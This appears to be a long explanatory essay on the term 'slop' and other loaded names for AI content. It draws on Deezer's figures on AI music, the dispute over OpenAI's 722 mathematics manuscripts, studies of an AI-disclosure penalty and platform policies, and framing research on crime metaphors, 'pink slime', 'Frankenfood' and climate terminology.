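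In early May 2024 a user of X called Gabe complained that every Google search now began with "a wall of LLM slop", meaning the AI-written summaries Google was placing above some search results. Another user, deepfates, quoted the complaint and predicted that "slop" would enter the dictionary as the term for unwanted AI-generated content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. One Man and His Blog's *An unstoppable tide of server-generated slop* (2024) reproduces both posts. Deepfates said he was watching the usage emerge, though people sometimes credit him with inventing it.

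Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about LLMs, saw the prediction and made the case for the word the next day in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). He wrote as an enthusiast who uses these models for many purposes, but he considered it rude to share AI output without reviewing it. He stressed that not all AI-generated content is slop, just as not all advertising is spam. Later that month he told *The Guardian* that before "spam" came into general use, it wasn't necessarily clear to everyone that sending unwanted marketing messages was bad behavior. He hoped "slop" would have the same effect. A name can plausibly help create a social norm this way, but people may also have come to dislike junk email because they received a lot of it.

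In June 2024 *The New York Times* ran the headline "First Came 'Spam.' Now, With A.I., We've Got 'Slop'", and Bach shared the article on a linguists' mailing list (*Slop*, 2024). One of the article's examples of slop was Google's suggestion that nontoxic glue would help cheese stick to a pizza, which many people would have called a hallucination. "Slop" lost Oxford's 2024 word of the year to "brain rot", but Merriam-Webster chose it as word of the year in December 2025 (Willison, 2025).

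Merriam-Webster wrote that amid all the talk of AI threats, "slop" set a tone that was "less fearful, more mocking". The company's president, Greg Barlow, called the word "almost a defiant word", according to Deseret News (2025). Merriam-Webster also joked that AI sometimes doesn't seem "too superintelligent" when it comes to replacing human creativity. The joke is fair about talking-cat videos, which were among the dictionary's examples, but these videos show what somebody thought was worth publishing and are poor evidence of what the most capable systems can do.

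The word has also produced compounds. Willison proposed "slom" for spam written with AI, but it did not catch on. "Workslop", which Merriam-Webster mentions as a name for reports that waste coworkers' time, did much better. It became popular through a September 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review* by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In their survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40 percent said they had received workslop in the past month. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, ran the survey through its own research arm and stands to gain if employers worry about how their staff work. The respondents also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, so the figure partly measures suspicion.

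### What counts as slop?

Merriam-Webster defines slop as "digital content of low quality", produced "usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". On the page where he collects his posts about slop, Willison describes it as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". His definition doesn't require low quality or large quantity, so a single unrequested AI memo that the sender hadn't reviewed would qualify, even if it were good.

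The table applies both definitions to four cases.

| Case | Low quality? | In quantity? | Made with AI? | Unrequested and unreviewed? | Slop for the dictionary? | Slop for Willison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careless article by a person | Yes | Often | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A good AI picture | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| An AI song uploaded for fraud | Not always | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it's bad | Yes |
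| OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Unrequested, partly checked | Disputed | Only the unchecked ones |

A writer paid by the piece could turn out thirty city guides in a week without visiting any of the cities. A guide that sends a tourist to a restaurant that closed years ago is just as unhelpful if a person wrote it. The dictionary's definition might cover such guides if "usually" applies to "by means of artificial intelligence" as well as to "in quantity", but most readers would take AI to be part of the definition.

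One of Willison's examples shows how hard this line is to draw. He called a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists a "perfect example of slop". Microsoft had said in 2023 that the guide was produced by algorithmic techniques with human review, not by a large language model. If that is right, the guide was neither AI-generated nor unreviewed, as Willison's test requires, even though it is the sort of content he was complaining about.

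Suppose someone spends an afternoon adjusting an AI picture of her grandmother's old shop, checks it against family photographs and gives it to her grandmother, who loves it. Neither definition counts this as slop. People who call all AI images slop use the word to mean only that AI made them, which leaves them without a word to distinguish this picture from one of the thousands of fake images in a Facebook feed.

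Readers seldom know whether anyone reviewed a text, so they judge it by its style. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) lists signs of slop that people on social media point to, including overused words, little information per sentence and answers formatted as lists. It finds no clear definition that would let researchers measure slop directly, and sets out to build one from the qualities that lead people to use the word. It also notes that human writing can come across as slop and that not all AI writing does. A person who writes in a bland, list-heavy style may therefore be accused of producing slop regardless of how she works.

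### How much AI music do people hear?

Fraudulent songs are a common kind of slop on streaming services. These services typically divide revenue by number of plays, so a fraudster can upload thousands of tracks, have bots play them and collect royalties. AI makes it easier to produce that many tracks. The French streaming service Deezer found that about 70 percent of the plays of AI tracks were fraudulent. When its staff first noticed the tracks, they wondered whether they had found a new musical scene, its researcher Moussallam told Michigan Public (2025). He described much of the music as essentially spam.

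"Spam" is a better word than "slop" here, because the fraud doesn't depend on the music being bad. The tracks may well be pleasant. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97 percent of people who took a blind test with two AI songs and one human song failed to tell them apart.

Deezer has published unusually detailed figures on AI music. The table combines figures from its October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), with its April figures (Deezer, 2026) and earlier ones from Michigan Public and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*.

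| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Nearly 30,000 | About 20% | Not given |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | About 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Half of new music is AI-generated, but the last column shows that AI tracks' share of streams is at most a fifteenth of that. Someone who read only the first figure might think that half of what people hear is AI-generated too. Bots also account for most of the streams of AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of them were fraudulent in 2025. If that still holds, people listening to AI tracks may account for as little as 15 to 45 of every 10,000 streams.

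These figures depend on Deezer's own detector, which it licenses to other companies and which may miss some tracks. Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, which partly explains the low exposure. Listeners may hear more AI music on a service that recommends it.

Deezer's November survey seems to point the other way. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer (2026), and 74 percent of those who stream music thought they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists. But of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57 percent had at least one. The survey and the count cover different people, so they don't prove that any given listener was mistaken. "At least one" is also a low bar. If everyone had 500 tracks and each track had the same independent chance of being AI-generated, a chance of just 0.17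 percent would be enough:

1 − (1 − 0.0017)^500 ≈ 0.57

Most people could have some AI music in their libraries even if AI made hardly any of the music they play.

### Are 722 mathematics manuscripts pollution?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A specialist who needed two weeks to understand each manuscript would take about 28 years to read them all.

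The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make this imbalance their main complaint in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They call the release "industrial pollution" and its contents noise, though they don't use the word "slop". In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to accept a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that AI has made proofs almost effortless to write, while the attention needed to absorb them is as scarce as ever. Like De Toffoli and Duede, they think a correct proof is of little use if nobody can learn from it.

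If "low quality" means incorrect, "slop" is a poor description of these manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the only immediate withdrawals, about 0.4 percent of the total. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that all three had the same sign error and none came with code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. DeMillo and Lipton count 162 manuscripts with Lean-verified proofs, while Xena, writing in November, counts 290 results with Lean code. OpenAI had said it would keep adding such code, which may explain the difference.

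A reader still has to check what each piece of code proves. In about 38 of the 290 cases, Xena found that the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. This supports DeMillo and Lipton's complaint that mathematicians must spend time checking whether the formal statement matches the original question. These gaps don't suggest that the mathematics is wrong, and Xena had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

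*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar mixture of real results and careless details in eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OSVerify, an AI checking system, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. The French article *« De la pure folie »* ("Pure madness") reports that many mathematicians also criticized the manuscripts for being unclear and for failing to credit earlier work, while others praised some of the results. OpenAI has promised better explanations and citations in future releases.

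"Pollution" is a stronger charge than "slop" in one way, because it could be true even if every proof were correct. The volume alone could do harm. But mathematicians can ignore a repository, whereas people who live near a factory can't choose not to breathe its smoke. DeMillo and Lipton themselves say that mathematicians have no obligation to read any of it, which makes it harder to accept their claim that OpenAI is turning mathematicians into unpaid content moderators.

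"Pollution" also suggests that the material is worthless, which doesn't seem to be true. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, calls the manuscripts a "treasure mine" and searches 38 of the 372 groups for lemmas, constructions and methods that others might reuse. Xie leaves their validity and novelty for further study, so this isn't yet proof of their value, but it shows that at least one mathematical reader expects to learn something from them.

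DeMillo and Lipton also discuss the mathematician Terence Tao's worry that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" the field by discouraging people from looking for more insightful routes to the same result. This is a better argument for "pollution" than the one about wasted reading time. A correct solution would discourage people more than a wrong one, so the harm comes from manuscripts that succeed. A doctoral student who has spent three years on a problem and finds it solved overnight has a real grievance, but "slop" would be a strange name for a correct solution.

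Mathematicians' reactions range from excitement to frustration, according to Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They support using AI to put mathematics into computer-checkable form but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. They care more about how carefully people do the work than about whether a machine is involved.

### Do people rate the same work lower when told that AI made it?

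People may rate even good AI content lower when they know an AI made it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tested this in 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. In one, 1,342 people in the United States each read a poem that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that ChatGPT was the author and told the rest that it was "a poet". Everyone then rated the poem's quality, creativity and enjoyability from 1 to 7.

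Across all the experiments, telling people about the AI lowered their ratings by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. For a poem that would otherwise have scored 5, that is about 0.3 points. The effect varied, and in one experiment it was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people. Much of the drop seemed to come from readers finding the work less authentic when they thought an AI had written it.

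Raj told PsyPost, in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the research has no bearing on how good AI writing is, because the text stayed the same. The readers weren't necessarily irrational, since a person can reasonably value a letter less after learning that the sender didn't write it. But if she also decides that the letter is badly written, the label has misled her.

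A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed people one of two roughly 200-word stories by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some saw a human author's name, others saw Claude's and the rest saw no author. Excluding people who failed a memory or comprehension check reduced the sample from 300 to 254.

| Label on the story | Average rating (1–7) | Estimated writing time (geometric mean) |
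|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| AI author | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| No author given | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The story with no author got the lowest rating, and a dislike of AI can't easily explain that. But the gap between the human and AI labels was 0.20 points, or about 4 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 0.44 points either way. That range includes both zero and a penalty as large as the 6.2 percent in the bigger project. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and the bigger project is better evidence that a small penalty exists.

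The difference in estimated writing time was much clearer. People who thought a story had taken longer to write also tended to enjoy it more, whatever the label. This suggests that people object to AI content partly because of the lack of effort, which fits Willison's complaint about unreviewed text. People who disliked AI were also less willing to recommend the story when it had an AI label, while people who liked AI showed no such preference.

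For news and information, researchers have tested whether people believe a text as well as whether they like it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of adults in the United Kingdom, half of whom saw a text with an AI label. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited other effects. The researchers suggest that earlier experiments gave mixed results partly because they relied on volunteers.

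These experiments tested plain statements such as "Author: Claude", which identify the text's source. None used the word "slop", which adds an insult and a judgment of quality. Its effect might therefore be larger, or it might be smaller if readers dismiss the word as name-calling. To find out, researchers would need to give people the same text with the same information about its origin and vary only whether they call it "slop".

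### What do private rules target?

Roth (2025) reports in *Merriam-Webster’s 2025 word of the year is ‘slop’* that YouTube, Wikipedia, Spotify and Pinterest all acted against AI slop in 2025. Their rules differ in what they cover, and hardly any institution tries to judge quality directly.

Some rules restrict work because it was made with AI, regardless of its quality. Deezer excludes fully AI-generated tracks from its recommendations and plans to let users remove them from search results by the end of 2026. Gentoo, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, has banned AI-written contributions since April 2024. Such rules are simple to state, but they exclude careful work along with careless work, and they do nothing about bad work by people.

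Other rules target quantity. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that its policy on "inauthentic content" bars mass-produced and repetitive videos from earning advertising money. It did not ban AI videos as such. The academic preprint site SSRN removed 253 papers that the statistician Nicholas Polson had written or co-written within a year. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes SSRN as saying that the most significant issue was "the unusual submission activity". Polson acknowledged using AI and defended the quality of the papers.

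The preprint server arXiv went further on 1 October 2026, when it limited every submitter to two papers a month, a measure it called a stopgap response to AI. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to post 722 manuscripts. But the cap doesn't limit how many people submit, and it applies equally to a careful author with three good papers and a careless one with thirty.

Wikipedia's approach is closest to Willison's definition. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete a page quickly if it shows clear signs that an LLM wrote it and nobody reviewed it. These signs include references to works that don't exist and a chatbot's remarks to its user left in the text. The rule catches only the most careless authors, since anyone who reads the page once can remove the obvious signs. But it targets the behavior people object to and gives authors a reason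 to check their work.

Institutions can also remove the reward for producing junk. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after a flood of poor submissions, many written with AI. In July, Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that Deezer would start deleting tracks that were linked to fraud or that nobody had played for months. The policy applies to both human and AI music. It should work better against royalty fraud than a quality test would, because a song used for fraud can still be good.

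These institutions use origin and quantity as substitutes for quality because judging quality takes expert readers, whose time is scarce. When a platform says it is acting against slop, users therefore need to know whether its rule covers origin, quantity or quality. A listener who wants to avoid all AI music needs a rule about origin, but a mathematician who only wants fewer trivial papers does not.

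### The industry's objection

Two weeks after Merriam-Webster's announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in a blog post that people needed to "get beyond the arguments of slop vs sophistication". He wanted them to think of AI as a tool that amplifies human abilities. Critics responded by calling the company "Microslop".

Nadella's objection is reasonable when people use "slop" for anything made with AI, because the same tool can produce a useless report and a useful one. But he runs a company that sells AI, and he presented the dispute as being about the quality of the technology. Willison, who likes LLMs, was originally complaining about how people use them. Better models won't resolve that complaint, since a person can still send a colleague forty generated pages without reading them first. Companies have some control over how much of this material there is. Meta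 and OpenAI both released apps for AI-generated video in 2025, which made it easier to produce such content in bulk.

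## What have loaded names done in earlier disputes?

The four AI labels have been in wide public use for only a few years. People have argued over loaded names for crime, food and the climate for much longer, and researchers have tested some of those names in experiments.

### Is crime a beast or a virus?

In the best-known experiment on metaphor and policy, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011, *Metaphors We Think With*) gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighborhood, and the other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighborhood. Both versions gave the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

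The researchers sorted the answers into enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, and reform, such as reducing poverty or improving schools. Among students who saw crime described as a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, compared with 56 percent of those who saw it described as a virus.

A second experiment changed only one word, so that crime was either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city. The gap was almost as large, at 71 percent to 54 percent. But the word affected people's answers only when it described crime. When people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, the two groups gave nearly identical answers.

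The metaphor's effect also depended on where it appeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked other readers which part of the problem they would investigate. When the metaphor opened the report, 40 percent of the beast group and 22 percent of the virus group chose the police or the prisons. When it came in the last sentence, the groups did not reliably differ. The researchers concluded that a metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next. For example, the report's statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened" might mean too few police officers or too little prevention.

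When the researchers asked readers which part of the report had mattered most to their answer, only 3 percent in the first experiment and 7 percent in the second picked the metaphor. Most picked the crime figures. These answers are limited evidence that readers were unaware of the metaphor's influence, because someone could notice it and still think that a 50 percent rise in murders mattered more.

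Such readers weren't necessarily irrational either, because a loaded word can add information. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), including Thibodeau, make this argument in their review *The Psychology of Framing*. Someone who knows nothing about Addison could reasonably take "beast" as a hint about the kind of crime the writer has in mind.

### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four similar experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a plain version, "Crime is a problem", to test whether either metaphor changed what readers would otherwise think. For half of the readers, they also replaced phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have extended the metaphor.

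Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". These differences could easily be due to chance. The three smaller experiments found no effect of the metaphor either, though each had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect.

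Reading about crime did change people's minds, whichever word they saw. In the first American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before the report to 1.15 after it, so the topic and the figures seem to have mattered much more than the metaphor. Steen and colleagues acknowledge that their materials may have favored enforcement, because the report described a sudden surge in crime and three of the five policies counted as enforcement.

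The original researchers replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015). Much of their reply concerned one of the five policies, which combined neighborhood watch programs with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. But on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated it 59 in the earlier research and 37 in 2014.

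Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified this policy as reform and combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new experiment of their own. In the combined data, 34.0 percent of beast readers and 29.6 percent of virus readers chose enforcement. An analysis of the same data under the old classification had pointed in the opposite direction. The new classification is sensible, but it's hard to put much trust in the effect because its direction depends on how one answer is classified.

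Their other new experiment avoids this problem by offering only two choices, more street patrols or better schools. Among the 521 participants, 61.0 percent of those who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, as did 53.4 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. This is better evidence that the metaphor has some effect, but the gap is 7.6 points, compared with 18 points in the first experiment in 2011.

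The metaphor's effect also shrank relative to political differences. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor shifted opinion by 18 to 22 points, more than the 8-point gap between Republicans and everyone else. In the two-choice experiment, 70.7 percent of Republicans and 48.8 percent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the metaphor's. A single word probably can influence what people want done about crime, but by much less than Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in 2011.

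### How large are the effects on average?

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. They included only studies that compared a metaphor with non-metaphorical wording, which ruled out the 2011 crime experiments but let in Steen and colleagues' four. They measured each effect as

*d* = (average with the metaphor − average without it) / standard deviation of people's answers

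If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who read the metaphor leans further in its direction is Φ(*d*/√2), assuming answers in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the metaphor had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Type of metaphor and outcome | Studies | *d* | Chance that the metaphor reader leans further its way |
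|---|---|---|---|
| All metaphors, all outcomes | 91 | 0.11 | 53% |
| Metaphorical concepts, all outcomes | 36 | 0.22 | 56% |
| Metaphorical words, all outcomes | 55 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Metaphorical words, beliefs only | 16 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Metaphorical words, attitudes only | 44 | 0.03 | 51% |

A metaphorical concept can run through a whole message without any metaphorical words. A journalist who covers an election by reporting who is ahead treats it as a game, even if the article contains no sporting terms. Calling an LLM a stochastic parrot once is closer to the row for words, while an essay that describes chatbots throughout as if they were parrots is closer to the row for concepts, where the effects are larger.

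Metaphorical words had a clearer effect on beliefs than on attitudes. "Hallucination" might therefore change what someone thinks is happening inside a chatbot without changing how much they like it. But the estimate for beliefs is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from 0.06 to 0.48. Brugman and colleagues found no reliable effect on people's intentions, though only five studies had measured them.

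The true averages may be somewhat smaller, because positive results are easier to publish. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and other sources, although that difference could be due to chance. An earlier analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002), also found a small effect. The correlation between metaphorical wording and attitude change was 0.07, so the wording accounted for about half of one percent of the differences between people.

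### "Pink slime"

The most expensive dispute over a loaded name in recent decades concerned a product that its manufacturer, Beef Products, Inc. (BPI), calls lean finely textured beef. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lean Finely Textured Beef* (2012), BPI buys fatty beef trimmings, heats them and spins them in a centrifuge to separate the fat from the meat. It then treats the meat with ammonia gas to kill bacteria such as *E. coli*. Processors mixed the treated meat into ground beef to make it leaner, and it often made up 10 to 20 percent of the total. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) approved the ammonia treatment in 2001 and did not require companies to mention it on the label.

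Gerald Zirnstein, a microbiologist at the department, called the product "pink slime" in a 2002 email, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABC and meat producer settle $1.9-billion lawsuit over ‘pink slime’* (2017). He thought selling the mixture as ordinary ground beef was fraudulent. The public learned of the phrase in December 2009, when *The New York Times* published an article based partly on the email. In April 2011 the chef Jamie Oliver attacked the product on television, pouring what looked like household ammonia over beef trimmings. McDonald's, Burger King and Taco Bell stopped using it that year, although McDonald's said no particular event had prompted its decision.

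On 7 March 2012 ABC News reported that 70 percent of the ground beef in supermarkets contained "pink slime", which it described as trimmings that had once gone only into dog food and cooking oil. Two days earlier, another outlet had reported that the USDA was buying 7 million pounds of it for school lunches, and an online petition called for the department to stop. Large grocery chains soon announced they would stop selling ground beef containing the product, and the USDA let schools choose whether to buy it. BPI, which made the product, says its sales fell from about 5 million pounds a week to less than 2 million. It closed three of its four plants and laid off more than 700 workers.

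BPI sued ABC, arguing that the coverage had misled people into thinking the product was unsafe, wasn't nutritious and wasn't beef. It sought up to $1.9 billion, which South Dakota's food-disparagement law could have tripled to $5.7 billion. They settled on confidential terms in June 2017, a few weeks into the trial. Disney, which owns ABC, then reported a $177 million charge for settling litigation. Insurance Journal's *South Dakota ‘Pink Slime’ Defamation Suit Cost ABC Network $177M* (2017) notes that Disney did not tie this figure directly to the case, though the case was the only lawsuit it named. BPI's attorney said that insurers had paid an additional amount, according to the Associated Press' *Attorney* (2017).

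The settlement doesn't show how much damage the phrase "pink slime" did. ABC never retracted its reports, and no jury decided whether they were false. ABC also didn't invent the phrase, as Roberts (2017) points out in *Disney Paid $177 Million to Settle ABC ‘Pink Slime’ Case*.

The phrase had been public for more than two years when supermarkets abandoned the product, which suggests that the name alone wasn't enough to make them do so. The coverage in March 2012 added a national television audience, the claim about 70 percent of ground beef, and the news that children were eating the product at school. If ABC had used the official name and still told viewers about ammonia, dog food and the missing label, many would probably have objected. People who already distrusted the meat industry would have had another reason to distrust it, because companies had been selling them the product without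 telling them.

The Congressional Research Service says the media's use of the phrase raised the product's "yuck" factor and implied safety problems. The USDA considered the product safe, and groups such as the Consumer Federation of America had praised the ammonia treatment as a way to control dangerous bacteria. If the phrase persuaded people that the beef was more likely to make them ill, it misled them. But they also learned from the controversy that their ground beef might contain an ingredient not listed on the label.

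The USDA Economic Research Service's *Effect of Media on Consumer Demand for Lean Finely Textured Beef Muted* (2014) reports that the coverage seemed to affect demand for ground beef only for several months in 2012. Shoppers couldn't easily avoid an ingredient that wasn't on the label, but a supermarket chain could remove it from hundreds of stores with one decision. Much of the damage to BPI therefore probably came from a few corporate buyers who were guessing what their customers would tolerate.

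A survey by McKendree, Widmar and Widmar suggests that many of those customers knew little about lean finely textured beef. Only 11 percent of respondents said they had bought it in the past six months, although 80 percent had bought ground beef. The researchers wondered whether people connected the two products. Most respondents said they wouldn't buy lean finely textured beef in future, although many couldn't have known whether they had already eaten it.

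### "Frankenfood"

"Frankenfood" means food from genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, for example so the plants can survive a weedkiller. Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, coined the word in a letter to *The New York Times* in June 1992, just after the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would treat most GM foods like any others. Lewis joked that it might be time for the villagers to light their torches and head for the castle. The word compares the food to Frankenstein's monster, so it implies that scientists have made something dangerous that they can't control.

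British newspapers widely used "Frankenfood" and "Frankenstein food" in early 1999. Supermarkets there removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. But in the United States, where Lewis coined the word, farmers kept planting GM crops, which now make up more than 90 percent of the country's corn and soybeans. If the word had been decisive, Americans should have reacted at least as strongly as Europeans.

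The British public had other reasons for distrust. In March 1996 the government announced that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after ministers had spent years saying that beef was safe. Later that year, American shipments of mixed GM and conventional soybeans began arriving in Europe, so shoppers couldn't tell which they were eating. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. Other scientists criticized the experiment, but newspapers took up the story again in February 1999.

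"Frankenfood" had been in use for four years when two British supermarket chains started selling purée made from GM tomatoes in 1996. They labeled it clearly, charged less for it than for ordinary purée, and sold plenty of it until the controversy grew. In 1999, British shoppers encountered the word and the potato story together while they still remembered mad cow disease, and nobody ran an experiment that could separate the effects of the three. The word probably helped opponents by giving them a vivid image that fit in a headline, but the history doesn't show that GM food would have done better without it.

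In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. The word "Frankenfood" misleads people if it convinces them otherwise. But some people use it to object to corporate control of seeds or to interference with nature, and evidence about food safety doesn't resolve those objections.

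Many Americans share the fear that "Frankenfood" expresses. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 49 percent of US adults said that GM foods were worse for people's health than other foods. Most of them presumably kept eating GM foods, because GM corn and soybeans are used in animal feed, cooking oil and sweeteners, and a national labeling rule only became mandatory in 2022. That rule uses "bioengineered", a much less alarming term.

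### "Climate crisis" and "climate change"

Climate researchers have done what the food disputes lack, an experiment that gives different people different names for the same thing. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked more than 2,000 Americans whether they thought it was happening, using one name or the other. Among Republicans, 44.0 percent said yes when asked about "global warming" and 60.2 percent said yes when asked about "climate change". About 87 percent of Democrats said yes with either name.

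The 16-point gap among Republicans may not be due to the names alone, because the two questions also differed in meaning. In one, the world's temperature may have been "going up", and in the other it may have been "changing". A person who thinks the climate varies without getting warmer could consistently accept the second and reject the first. The experiment shows that wording can matter in a survey, but not that people respond differently to two names for the same claim.

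"Climate crisis" is closer to the AI labels because it adds a judgment about how serious the problem is. In 2019 *The Guardian* told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change". In *Upping the ante?* (2021), Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart showed readers news posts that used different terms for climate change. The stronger terms made no clear difference to readers' emotions or their support for climate policies, and readers found posts with "climate emergency" slightly less credible.

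In *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024), Danielle Goldwert and colleagues compared ten terms, including "climate crisis" and "global warming", among more than 6,000 people in 63 countries. In this much broader test, too, the choice of term did not affect how willing people were to act. Editors may still have good reasons to prefer "climate crisis", such as thinking it more accurate, but they shouldn't expect it to persuade many readers.

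Most participants in these experiments had already heard about the climate for years under several names. The null results therefore cover only the effect of reading "climate crisis" one more time, not how opinions would have developed if nobody had ever used the phrase. The same limit applies to research on AI.

### When does a name matter?

Names probably have more influence on people who haven't already formed an opinion. Steen and colleagues suggest this may be one reason their metaphors had no effect. In the two experiments where they measured opinions beforehand, those opinions strongly predicted people's later ones. Existing opinions would also help explain why the climate terms did so little. But the evidence is mixed, because Steen and colleagues cite some research in which framing worked best on people with little political knowledge and other research in which it worked best on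 people with some.

How much a loaded name affects people's views of AI depends on the question. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has seen how often it is wrong, and hearing "hallucination" again may not change their estimate much. Far fewer people have watched an AI agent at work, so a phrase such as "stochastic parrot" may be most of what they have to judge it by.

A loaded name also has an advantage when there is no good alternative. "Lean finely textured beef" was accurate but so clumsy that even people defending the product had trouble avoiding the nickname "pink slime". By contrast, someone who dislikes "climate crisis" can say "climate change" and be understood. "Hallucination" has this advantage, since few people outside research use "confabulation". "Stochastic parrot" is in a weaker position because it competes with "assistant", "agent" and plain "AI", which companies spend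 heavily to promote. "Slop" has a neutral alternative in "AI-generated content", but that term also covers careful work.

Most of these experiments showed people a word once, for a few minutes, so the effect of repetition is harder to assess. Small effects could add up. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people who read the metaphor first looked for information that fitted it, which might strengthen the original impression over time. "Pink slime" had already appeared in print, but it did its damage when it was on the news night after night. "Hallucination" and "slop" are certainly repeated often enough for effects to build up, but a metaphor can also lose its force, as the one in "computer virus" has.

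Finally, a name seems to matter more when people can easily act on it. A supermarket could replace BPI's product with other lean beef, and British chains could find ingredients that weren't genetically modified. But shoppers can't avoid a warming climate by choosing a different product, and Americans who distrusted GM food often had no label to look for.

Of the four AI labels, "slop" comes closest to meeting this condition. It expresses disgust, as "pink slime" did, and people can often respond by scrolling past. Streaming services and video platforms are in the supermarkets' position, because they can remove or hide material for millions of users at once. People have a harder time refusing an AI system that an employer has installed or a search engine has built into its results. Someone who worries that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe will hardly reduce the danger by canceling a subscription.

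## Do the labels change what people believe about AI?

A label can influence only the people who come across it, and by late 2025 many Americans didn't recall coming across even a common one like "hallucination". *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025. The table gives some of the answers.

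| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up | 46.6% | 23.5% | 29.9% |
| Knows what people mean by AI "hallucinating" | 39.7% | 22.6% | 37.7% |
| Has seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real | 53.3% | 24.7% | 22.0% |
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong | 74.4% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written | 18.0% | 31.1% | 50.9% |

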